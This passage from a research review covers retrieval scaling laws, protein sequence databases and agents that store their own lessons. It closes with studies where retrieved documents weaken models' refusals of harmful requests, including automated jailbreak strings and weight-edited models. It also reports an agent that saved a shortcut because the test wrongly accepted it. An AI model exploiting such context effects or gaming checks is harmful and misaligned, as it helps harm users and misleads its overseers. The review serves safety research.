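A store drawn from the web can also contain the test itself. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems in their datasets. They removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 problem, and repeated the tests. The gain on MMLU barely changed, while the gain on MATH-500 shrank but was still substantial. This check catches copied questions but can miss a paraphrase. They ran no such check for SimpleQA, where the whole task is to find a page that states the answer. The exact training data for Llama 3.1 is also unknown. It probably overlaps a lot with the store, but the Llama result isn't a clean test of reusing old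 data, unlike the experiment with their own five models.

### A scaling law for data stores

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied model size, the amount of training and store size together. The researchers trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. The stores came from the same web collection and held up to 20 billion tokens. Each larger store contained all the smaller ones, so a change in score came from the added text. In the main experiment, the store held only pages that the model had not trained on.

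Their main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, calculated per character. It falls towards 1 as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the score from the sizes involved:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + η × R/10⁹)

P(N, D) = A × (N/10⁹)^(−α) + B × (D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

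The first line subtracts the gain from retrieval from the perplexity without a store, which the second line gives. The symbols are:

- L is the predicted perplexity of the correct answer.
- N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and R the number of tokens in the store.
- P is the perplexity of the model alone. A and α set how it falls as the model grows, and B and β how it falls with more training data. L₀ is the floor that remains however large N and D become.
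- C sets the overall size of the gain from retrieval.
- δ (delta) sets how the gain depends on model size. If it is positive, smaller models gain more.
- ζ (zeta) does the same for training tokens per weight. If it is positive, models with less training gain more.
- η (eta) sets how early the gain appears as the store grows from nothing.

For Natural Questions, the fitted values are C = 0.01321, δ = 0.604, ζ = 0.258 and η = 10⁶. For a model with 1 billion weights (N) and 10 billion training tokens (D), N/10⁹ and (D/N)/10 both equal 1, so the reduction in perplexity is 0.01321 × log(1 + 10⁶ × R/10⁹), where R is the number of tokens in the data store. With the natural logarithm, a store of 1 billion tokens lowers perplexity by 0.01321 × 13.82 ≈ 0.183, and a store of 20 billion lowers it by 0.01321 × 16.81 ≈ 0.222. The first billion tokens therefore provide 82% of the reduction achieved with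 20 billion.

Under the same law, a model with 3 billion weights and ten training tokens per weight would get about half as much benefit from the same store (3^(−0.604) ≈ 0.515).

The measured gains levelled off even earlier than this calculation implies. In the median experiment, a store of one token per weight already gave 91% of the largest observed gain. For a model with 1 billion weights, that is a store of 1 billion tokens. Part of the mismatch may come from η, which the fitting procedure capped at 10⁶. Every test hit that cap, and a higher η would make the curve flatter over the measured range. The law is therefore useful for comparing stores of the sizes tested, but unreliable for very small ones. Its average error was 6.3% on combinations of model and training data left out of the fit. The error rose to 11% when a whole model size was left out, mostly because of poor predictions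 for the 30-million-weight model.

Which models gain most depends on the measure. On seven of nine tests, smaller models with less training had larger gains in perplexity. When Singh and colleagues instead fitted the law to the error rate, on the six multiple-choice tests that allowed it, both exponents were negative, so larger models and those with more training gained more. According to the fits for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, ten times as many training tokens per weight would shrink the gain in perplexity by about 31% but multiply the gain in accuracy by more than six. Retrieved text can make the correct answer more likely but still less likely than a wrong one, in which case the model still picks a wrong option.

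Singh and colleagues also built stores from pages the models had already trained on. For models with 728 million to 3 billion weights, these stores produced 72 to 92% of the gain that new pages did. The advantage of new pages was largest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training increased. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' result that models improve a lot when they read their training data again. A tester therefore can't assume that a store is harmless because the model has already trained on everything in it.

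### Why one study found saturation and the other did not

Shao and colleagues saw no obvious saturation at 1.4 trillion tokens. Singh and colleagues, whose experiments differed in several ways, saw most of the gain within the first few billion tokens.

| | Shao and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing models, including Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights | New models with 30 million to 3 billion weights |
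| Largest store | 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Stored tokens per weight | About 200 for the 7-billion-weight model | Up to 20 |
| Contents of the store | Web pages, Wikipedia, books, papers, code | Filtered web pages |
| Main measure | Accuracy, and perplexity of running text | Perplexity of the correct answer |
| Embedding model | 177 million weights | 8 billion weights |

The simplest difference is the range of store sizes tested. Singh and colleagues' largest store is about 1.4% the size of MassiveDS, so their result can't rule out gains from larger stores. If performance rises with the logarithm of store size, a gain too small to notice over a twentyfold increase could be noticeable over a thousandfold increase.

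The choice of task matters as much. Shao and colleagues found their biggest gains in accuracy on factual questions, where a system needs one particular page and a larger store is more likely to contain it. Singh and colleagues included such questions but couldn't fit a law to their accuracy, because the share of exactly correct answers to Natural Questions and SimpleQA hardly changed. Their 91% figure is for perplexity, which may improve before the store contains the page that states the answer, because a few loosely related pages can make the right kind of answer more likely. Singh and colleagues read some of the text retrieved for factual questions and found that it often matched the topic but lacked the name or date needed.

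The embedding models also differ, but nobody has run the comparison that would isolate their effect. A stronger model could find the best pages in a small store and reach the plateau sooner. It could also keep finding useful pages in a store so large that a weaker model would miss them. Shao and colleagues used one embedding model for their full study because changing it would have meant indexing 1.4 trillion tokens again.

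None of the three recent studies tested a system close to those that leading developers run today. Fang and colleagues' largest model has 77.8 billion weights, and in most of the experiments the system searches once before the model answers, whereas current agents can search repeatedly. The trends can't safely be extended to larger models, because Fang and colleagues' gains on MMLU shrank as models grew, while Singh and colleagues' gains in accuracy increased. The studies test question answering, so they don't show how a larger store affects refusals or leaks of private data, or what happens when an agent writes the store itself.

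These experiments provide even less evidence about exclusive data. All the stores came from public sources, and the "new" pages in Singh and colleagues' experiment came from the same web collection as the training data. Two random samples of the web repeat much of the same information, which may be why new pages had so little advantage. Adding private records could have a quite different effect. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well once they had the right abstract, which suggests that text unlike anything a model has seen can help it much more.

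### Protein structure prediction

Protein structure prediction offers a second test of growing data stores, with a clearer measure of success. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the shape from the letters, and researchers can compare the prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory.

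AlphaFold2 doesn't work from the target protein alone. The system first searches databases for related proteins from other organisms and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment, a grid with one row per protein and one column per position. The model takes this grid as input. An invented example with five positions shows why it helps:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target protein | A | K | L | E | G |
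| Relative 1 | A | K | I | E | G |
| Relative 2 | A | E | L | K | G |
| Relative 3 | A | E | V | K | G |

K has a positive electric charge and E a negative one. In the target and relative 1, position 2 has K and position 4 has E. In the other two relatives they are swapped, so the two positions have opposite charges in every row. This suggests that they attract each other and lie close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. This pattern can't be detected from the target's row alone. Four rows would also be too few in practice, since two positions can match by chance, so the system needs many relatives that differ from one another.

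The database thus serves as a data store that can grow while AlphaFold2's weights stay the same. It has grown enormously because researchers now sequence DNA directly from seawater, soil and the human gut, without first growing the organisms in a laboratory. Biologists call these sequences metagenomic.

### What larger sequence databases add

*Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* (Zheng, Wuyun and colleagues, 2024) describes a search system that draws on 40 billion sequences, some from metagenomic databases assembled in-house. The team fed the system's alignments to AlphaFold2 and evaluated the predictions with the TM-score, which compares the overall shapes of the predicted and measured structures on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 usually means the predicted fold is right.

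Their cleanest comparison uses 54 protein complexes, structures in which several chains fit together. The complexes came from CASP, a competition held every two years in which participants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet released. The standard version of AlphaFold2 for complexes averaged 0.743. DeepMSA2's search and pairing methods raised the average to 0.784 with the same databases, and adding the in-house sequences raised it to 0.834. The better methods added 0.041 and the extra data 0.050. As in the earlier example of a weak and a strong model, the split could be different if the extra data were added first, but Zheng and colleagues didn't report results for the standard search with the extra sequences.

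The single-chain test of DeepMSA2 covered 132 difficult proteins or parts of proteins. The average score was 0.781 with AlphaFold2's own alignments and 0.821 with DeepMSA2's. Without the in-house sequences, DeepMSA2's average was significantly lower but still above 0.781, so the extra data explains only part of the 0.04 gain. Almost all of the gain came from the 46 cases that at least one system did not predict well, where the average rose from 0.517 to 0.626. On the other 86, it rose from 0.922 to 0.925. In one case, AlphaFold2's search found two related sequences and the prediction was wrong, with a score of 0.20. DeepMSA2 found 42, and the score rose to 0.73.

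In *Petascale Homology Search for Structure Prediction*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result from an even larger search. They looked for relatives of CASP15 proteins in 22 quadrillion letters of raw genetic data, over half of what one public archive held. They predicted structures with ColabFold, a faster system built around AlphaFold2, and left out the easiest proteins. With the usual database of about 740 million proteins, ColabFold predicted 52% of 62 protein domains (parts that fold on their own) with high accuracy. Adding the newly found sequences raised this to 66%, or about nine more domains.

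Buchfink, Barbé and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust*, concentrated on proteins that the standard databases cover badly. They grouped 19 billion sequences into clusters of related proteins and drew 10,000 clusters at random from those with between 30 and 100,000 members. From these they picked 473 proteins for which AlphaFold2's normal search found fewer than 30 relatives, and ran AlphaFold2 again with their own database. The model's confidence in its prediction, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose for 366 of the proteins and fell for 107. The average went from 52.9 to 62.6. (The paper also gives an average improvement of 7.73, which doesn't match the difference of 9.7 between those two figures.)

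This test was close to the most favourable possible, because every protein had few relatives in the old databases and at least 30 in the new one. Fewer than one in twenty of the sampled clusters met these conditions, so a random selection of proteins would presumably gain far less. The measure is also weaker than in the CASP studies, because it is the model's own estimate of its accuracy, unconfirmed by laboratory structures. Zheng and colleagues checked the estimate on 48 difficult human proteins and found that the fold was right 85% of the time when confidence was 70 or more. But many predictions with lower confidence also had the right fold, so higher confidence doesn't always mean that a wrong structure has become a right one.

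### When more sequences stop helping

In CASP14, the 2020 round that AlphaFold2 won, its accuracy depended little on the number of related sequences in the alignment. Most of the apparent disagreement with the studies above disappears if additional sequences help mainly when the alignment has few. Lee and colleagues cite the developers' finding that AlphaFold2's accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has about 30 diverse sequences or fewer. For the 132 difficult cases in Zheng and colleagues' study, AlphaFold2's standard search found 2,724 related sequences on average. Many proteins in such a competition therefore probably have so many related sequences that adding some would make little difference, while a few proteins have far fewer.

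Zheng and colleagues' results suggest a similar curve. They measured depth with an effective number of sequences, which counts near-copies as one and divides the total by the square root of the protein's length. For a protein of 400 amino acids, 20 clearly different relatives give a value of 20/√400 = 1, and 320 give 16. Average TM-scores were below 0.70 for values up to 1, about 0.85 for values between 1 and 16, and above 0.90 for values over 16. They found no exact threshold that guaranteed success.

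Many of the new sequences also repeat information already in the old ones. In Lee and colleagues' study, the enlarged search increased the number of sequences per alignment after filtering from 2,395 to 5,731, but a measure of how much the sequences differ from one another rose only about 11%, from 4.87 to 5.43.

The next large test had mixed results. For *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16*, Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) built an in-house database of more than 370 billion sequences, most of them short fragments. They ran AlphaFold2 with the same weights on standard and enlarged alignments, and scored how well the predicted contact surfaces between chains matched the real ones, again from 0 to 1. The effective number of sequences rose by a factor of 1.66 on average, but the score hardly changed for most targets. It rose substantially for three targets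 and fell from 0.870 to 0.609 for one. They found no clear relation between the increase in effective sequences and the gain in accuracy, and suggest that the extra sequences may also have introduced noise.

The largest increase in depth was for a protein from a virus that infects salt-loving microbes. Its effective number of sequences rose from 13.0 to 157.7, and its score rose from 0.500 to 0.857. The public server for AlphaFold3, a newer model, scored only 0.287 on this protein, though AlphaFold3 beat the standard AlphaFold2 on average across the competition. More data therefore helped more than a better model for this protein, although the new database added almost nothing for the typical target.

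Counting sequences for a whole complex can hide the same effect. Another target combined this viral protein with a second protein that already had many relatives. The effective number of sequences rose by only 12% for the complex but twelvefold for the viral protein, and the prediction improved substantially.

Some sequences are of little use because their species wasn't recorded. Zheng and colleagues' system has to pair sequences from the same species to predict how two different proteins fit together. Metagenomic sequences usually lack a species label, so the system couldn't use them for this pairing, and the average score for complexes of different proteins rose only from 0.895 to 0.930. In complexes made of copies of one protein, each sequence pairs with itself and needs no label. The average score for these complexes rose from 0.690 to 0.801.

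## Experiments with agents that store their own experience

People compiled the text collections and protein databases in the experiments above, but an AI agent can also build its own data store by writing notes on each task, which it then reads during later ones. In one experiment, this more than doubled an agent's success rate with no change to its weights. In others, agents that kept adding notes eventually did worse than agents with no memory.

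### The experience loop

The agent attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a lesson, and retrieves the lesson when a similar task comes up. The feedback may be a single bit (success or failure) or a full correction. Many deployed agents already get similar feedback, for instance when a customer accepts a solution or an employee edits a draft before sending it.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mock shopping website. The agent had to work out how much the account's owner had spent on food in March 2023, and it got the total wrong in all eight attempts. The same model, acting as a judge with access to the correct answer, found that the agent had missed some items and left out shipping. The system used these diagnoses to write a lesson: open every order in full, count all related items, and add each item's share of the shipping charge.

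In a later task, the agent had to find how much the owner had spent on home decoration on one day in January, and the system retrieved the lesson. In all eight attempts, the agent gave the correct answer of $265.69, including the item's $5 share of a $10 shipping charge. Without the lesson, it answered $260.69 every time. On another spending question, however, the agent retrieved the lesson, split the shipping equally again, and was wrong in all eight attempts.

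Reflexion was an early version of this loop. Voyager, another system from 2023, played Minecraft and saved working code as skills it could reuse in later tasks.

### Success rates as the store fills

*Learning on the Job* tested the loop on 97 customer service tasks for a fictional bank. Another model played the customer, and an attempt succeeded if the bank's database ended in the correct state. All three of the paper's authors work for The Memory Company, which built the memory system used in the test, so they have an interest in the result. They have released their test software and data.

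Every agent could search about 700 policy documents, whether or not it kept notes, so the experiment measures what an agent's own notes add to ordinary reference material. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks in each of four successive rounds. The table shows how many tasks Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, completed in each round.

| Agent's notes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
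|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Based on success or failure alone | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Based on the correct actions after each failure | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

The agent without notes stayed at about the same level, so the tasks were not getting easier. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, showed the same pattern. It went from 26 completed tasks in the first round to 48 in the fourth when it had notes based on corrections, but never completed more than 26 in a round without notes.

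The agent may have been looking up answers to tasks it had already seen. After a failure, it wrote a lesson of the form "when the customer is in this situation, then take these actions", and the software rejected the lesson unless it copied the key details of the correct solution word for word. The agent still had to recognise the situation, because the simulated customer behaved a little differently in each conversation. But the lessons seem to have helped very little with other tasks. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from nearly all the earlier tasks, yet agents with lessons did about as well in that round as agents without them. *Learning on the Job* attributes this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule. The agents learned to handle cases that came up again, which is useful to a bank, but the experiment doesn't show that they became better at banking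 in general.

### Moving a store to another model

The researchers then froze the two stores built from corrections, so that nothing could be added, and let each model search the other's.

| Model | No notes | Other model's store | Own store, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 49.5% |

Both models improved when given the other's notes. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral Large scored slightly higher than Sonnet did without notes. Mistral is much weaker than Sonnet, but its notes still helped Sonnet because they included solutions to some tasks that Sonnet usually failed.

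The two stores differed mainly in how much they held. While building its store, Sonnet completed 49 tasks that Mistral never completed on its own. With Sonnet's store, Mistral succeeded in 31% of its attempts at them. While building its own store, Mistral completed only seven tasks that Sonnet never completed on its own. With Mistral's store, Sonnet succeeded in 32% of its attempts at those, though seven tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

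The gain was therefore in the text of the store, and anyone with a copy could give much of the gain to a different model without moving or retraining either model. A company that replaces its model can keep what the old agent learned, and someone who copies the store can obtain part of an ability without the weights that produced it. A test of Mistral Large without notes would have put its success rate at about 6%, but it reached 29% when it could read Sonnet's store.

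The test behind these results was favourable because researchers tested each model on the same 97 tasks whose solutions it had read. In other experiments, another model's memory has sometimes done more harm than good.

In *Mem2Evolve*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and tested an agent's store on tasks different from those used to fill it. The agent saves written lessons, descriptions of specialist agents, and programs it writes to use as tools. They filled its store using GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and then tested it on seven other benchmarks, including mathematics, travel planning and online shopping. The agent did better on these than when it started with an empty store. So some stored experience can help beyond the tasks that produced it, at least when the store includes working tools.

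### Diminishing returns and decline

Cheng and colleagues also varied how much experience the agent started with. They filled the store using part of a benchmark and tested the agent on the rest. A small initial store produced most of the improvement, and enlarging it helped less and less. They suggest that the first records contain the most widely useful tools and lessons. Singh and colleagues found a similar early plateau when they enlarged stores of web text.

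Written lessons were also not the main source of the agent's ability. The full system averaged 70.2% across the benchmarks. That average fell by 10.3 points without the ability to create tools, by 4.7 without the lessons about doing tasks, and by 3.1 without the lessons about building tools.

Song and colleagues found that a growing store can eventually do harm. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 programming tasks and compared several kinds of memory. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures, and adds new ones without merging or deleting old ones. From time to time, the researchers paused the sequence to test each agent on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen.

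ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory both helped at first, but performance fell as their stores grew, and eventually both did worse than the same model without memory. They fell below that baseline sooner on the unseen tasks. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and Agent Workflow Memory held 270. The better of the two scored 62% on the early tasks and 60% on the unseen ones.

Song and colleagues' own system, Hippo, held only 83 entries at that point and scored 86% and 82%. A version that never deleted anything scored 72% and 66%. This comparison is the most informative because the two versions differ mainly in how they update the store. Deleting or replacing entries raised the scores by 14 to 16 points.

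Song and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. New entries may crowd out useful older ones in the search results, and a mistaken lesson may do damage each time the agent retrieves it. They did not measure how much each contributes.

### Chance and task order

Experiments with agent memory often report a single run in a single task order. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times in each setting, with GPT-5-mini as the main model. The tasks came from two web browsing sets, WebArena and VisualWebArena, and a third set involving business software.

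Results varied between runs even without memory, and adding memory increased the spread in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's 180 tasks involving GitLab, a website for software projects, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. This makes sense because a chance event early on changes the agent's notes, which then change what it does next. With two other models the increase was less consistent, but the gaps between runs were still large.

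Shuffling the tasks had a bigger effect on WebArena. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and memory | No memory | Usual order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
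| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points with tasks in the usual order and lost an average of 4.5 points when they were shuffled. The gain was not statistically significant after three runs or after six, so it may have been luck. The usual order also tends to put easier tasks first, as Ye and colleagues point out, which gives the agent a kind of curriculum that it wouldn't get from real users' requests.

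But memory may not explain the whole drop. The published tables give no separate results for the agent without memory on the shuffled orders. Some WebArena tasks change the website, for example by creating a project. If those changes carried over to later tasks, a new order could have affected an agent without memory too. The drop also did not appear on VisualWebArena, where ReasoningBank did slightly better after shuffling.

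Ye and colleagues also read some of the agents' notes and found a bad shortcut spreading through the store. When a map website failed to load a route, the agent estimated the journey from the straight-line distance. The test sometimes accepted the resulting answer, so the agent saved the shortcut as a lesson and used it again. The earlier the shortcut entered the store, the more often the agent retrieved it. In other cases the agent saved advice to use programming interfaces that it couldn't reach from its browser.

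These findings also matter for *Learning on the Job*, which built each store only once. Mistral's gain of 22 points from Sonnet's store is larger than any gap between runs that Ye and colleagues report. Sonnet's gain of 6.6 points from Mistral's store is no larger than the biggest of those gaps, so repeating the whole experiment could noticeably change that figure.

### What separates improvement from decline

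The designs that keep improving are more selective about what they store and can retire old lessons. On WebArena, Song and colleagues tested several ways of writing and updating lessons, using GPT-5.6 Sol for all of them.

| How the agent kept lessons | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Summarised each attempt separately, only added entries | 61.3% |
| Compared attempts, only added entries | 70.1% |
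| Compared attempts, repeatedly rewrote old entries | 54.6% |
| Compared attempts, replaced outdated entries (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Most of the difference came from comparing several attempts at the same task before writing anything. It's hard to tell from one failed attempt whether the plan was bad or just badly carried out. Lessons drawn from a mixture of successes and failures were also far more useful than lessons from failures alone, which raised later success by only 3.3 points.

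Replacing outdated entries added only 2.8 points in this test, compared with 14 to 16 points after 400 programming tasks. Such pruning may therefore matter more as a store grows, although the two tests used different tasks. When the model had more freedom to edit its notes and rewrote them repeatedly, the agent scored almost 10 points lower than with no memory, perhaps because each rewrite could lose a detail or condition that made the lesson work.

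Good feedback matters too, because an agent can succeed for the wrong reason. In an early version of Hippo, one task asked for software projects with more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was that there were none. The system saved a lesson about answering "N/A". On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" in every attempt, although matching projects existed. A later version saved instructions for sorting the projects by stars and checking the numbers, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts at the same three tasks. Song and colleagues had changed two parts of the system in between, so it's unclear which change fixed the problem. In a separate test, they replaced the judge's explanations with plain success or failure labels, and the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website.

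On WebArena, Hippo's judge could see the correct answers, which would not be available in many deployed systems. On a standard set of 500 programming tasks, the judge could not see the answers, and Hippo still raised the success rate from 81.5% to 88.5%. But the method takes a lot of computation, because the agent makes eight attempts at each task it learns from. Retrying without memory also helps. On four of the WebArena sites, an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts, but it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. Song and colleagues argue that any memory system should have to beat plain retries. Retries can substitute for memory, though, only if something can recognise which attempt was right.

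In *Live-Evo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that continually tests its lessons. It forecasts each real event twice, with and without its lessons. Once the outcome is known, it gives the lessons it used more weight if they improved the forecast and less if they made it worse. It adds a new lesson only if repeating an old forecast with that lesson gives a better result. A lesson written after the event could pass this check by hinting at the outcome, but its weight should then fall when it fails to help with new questions.

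The system was tested on 500 forecasting questions over ten weeks using the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities were from what happened, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. With GPT-4.1-mini, the score improved from 0.19 to 0.14. Since the questions kept changing, the agent couldn't have improved by storing answers. With three other models the improvement was only 3.0 to 4.5%, and on a second forecasting benchmark one of four models got slightly worse. Selecting lessons carefully may prevent a decline without producing a large gain.

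Another option is to move experience from the store into the model's weights. In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) periodically train a model on its stored experience. They remove records only if the updated model performs well enough without them, compared with the original model that can still read them. Performance stayed close to that of a system that kept every record. Because the gain is then in the weights, a tester would have to evaluate the model again.

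### Agents that share a store

Many agents can also share the memory system in *Learning on the Job*, so a lesson that one agent writes becomes available to all the others.

An agent that reads a shared store can start from what others have found, much as Mistral Large did with Sonnet's notes. A test of one agent alone would not measure any gains the group makes from sharing.

To measure that gain, a tester would need to compare the group with an equal number of agents that don't share their notes, because having more agents makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, even if none of them reads the others' notes.

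## Experiments on how a data store changes safety

A data store can affect whether a system refuses harmful requests and protects private information. Several research groups have tested models with and without retrieved text, and most of the models gave more unsafe answers with it. The groups disagree about the cause, which matters because removing dangerous documents from a store will fix the problem only if those documents cause it.

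### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, in 16 categories ranging from malware to unlicensed legal advice. Each model answered once on its own and once with five paragraphs that a keyword search picked from English Wikipedia. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified every answer as safe or unsafe.

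Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly less safely with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 9.2% with it. The number of categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so An and colleagues checked whether the retrieved paragraphs could explain the unsafe answers. They had two models judge each set of five paragraphs and counted a set as unsafe if both flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets counted as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

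| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe answers were more common with unsafe documents, but those documents were rare. For Llama-3-8B, safe sets contributed 0.947 × 7.9 ≈ 7.5 percentage points of unsafe answers and unsafe sets contributed 0.053 × 31.5 ≈ 1.7. About 82% of its unsafe answers came from documents that both the model's developer and the store's owner might have considered harmless. Most of the unsafe sets came up for questions about malware, so some of the gap between the last two columns may reflect the questions rather than the documents.

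Three models in the table don't fit the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed very safe with safe documents. Zephyr gave so many unsafe answers without retrieval that adding it made little difference. Gemma-7B looked slightly safer with safe documents, but probably because it was bad at using them. In a separate test with harmless questions, it refused to answer 22.2% of the time even though the answer was in the documents.

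An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading a pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses requests without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

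A weakness of the experiment is that models given documents were also instructed to answer from them, so the 7.9% measures the combined effect of the documents and the instruction.

Evaluating a model alone can also reveal weaknesses that the full system doesn't have. An and colleagues used two automated methods to search for strings of text that would make Llama-3-8B answer questions it had refused. The strings often worked on the model alone, but most failed once retrieval was on. Searching with the retrieved documents in place produced strings that worked better on the full system.

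### Does it matter what the text says?

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues tested five small models without retrieval, with retrieval from Wikipedia and with retrieval from the open web. Retrieval made the models refuse less often. Gemma3-4B, for example, refused 88% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval and 63% with Wikipedia. Moving from Wikipedia to the open web often made little further difference.

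For four of the models, Yu and colleagues also tested versions whose weights had been edited to disable refusals. They report that agents with retrieval were often less safe than these versions, which is true of several results on social bias. On harmful requests, however, the edited models had the worst safety scores in seven of eight comparisons. Retrieval made Gemma3-4B less safe, but by far less than editing the weights did. On a scale where 5 is safest, the model averaged 4.44 alone, 4.01 with Wikipedia and 2.91 with its refusals disabled.

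To look for the cause, Yu and colleagues varied the document search used with one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. A single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety. Searching four times and retrieving up to ten documents each time reduced safety only slightly more. A better search method, which raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7% in a separate test, often left safety slightly higher. They concluded that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its amount or the accuracy of the search.

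It is hard to tell from this experiment, though, whether the effect came from having documents at all or from what they said. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents and the quality of the search, but they didn't control what the documents said. They measured search quality on factual claims, so an improvement in it doesn't show whether the agent found more or less harmful text. The agents also had instructions to search and then answer, which the model alone did not, and Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may compete with safety training. Adding a safety reminder raised the refusal rate of Gemma3-4B with Wikipedia from 63% to 79%, still below the 88% it had alone.

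In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) controlled more of this by giving a model the same web page in different ways. They collected 1,405 real pages related to 320 harmful requests and tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance.

| How the page reached the model | Average harm score |
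|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Pasted into the harmful request | 2.47 |
| Fetched by the model after the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Fetched by the model first, with the harmful request in the next message | 2.44 |

Pasting the page into the request produced 0.67 of the 0.86-point rise between the first and third rows, and having the model fetch the page added the other 0.19. When the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request, the score fell back to about the level for pasted text. Nawal and colleagues call this a commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already started acting on. The way a system retrieves text therefore matters, but less than whether the model gets the text.

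They then gave the agents pages about unrelated subjects, and the score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. This contradicts the simplest version of Yu and colleagues' conclusion, that the presence of any text is enough to have an effect.

Relevant pages raised the score even when they opposed the harmful behaviour. The average was 2.25 with pages that contained warnings or counterarguments, and 2.91 with pages that helped. In one case, a model refused a request to write a threat but complied fully when given an emergency guide for fire wardens. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, so they must have come from the model's weights. Hiding the subject-specific words restored refusals. Nawal and colleagues think a page on the subject brings out related knowledge that the model would otherwise withhold.

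The effect was much smaller in most of the tested models from leading companies. Opposing pages raised the score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Helpful and opposing pages can also differ in ways other than their position, such as length or authority, which limits the comparison between them.

### Controlling what the documents contain

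Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) point out in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that earlier studies measured whole retrieval systems without controlling what the documents said. Because a poor search may miss the dangerous document and make a model look safe, they chose the documents themselves. For each of 346 harmful questions, a model received no documents, a Wikipedia article that at least partly answered the question, articles on the same topic that didn't answer it, or random harmless articles.

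They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model gave the specific harmful information the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
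| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

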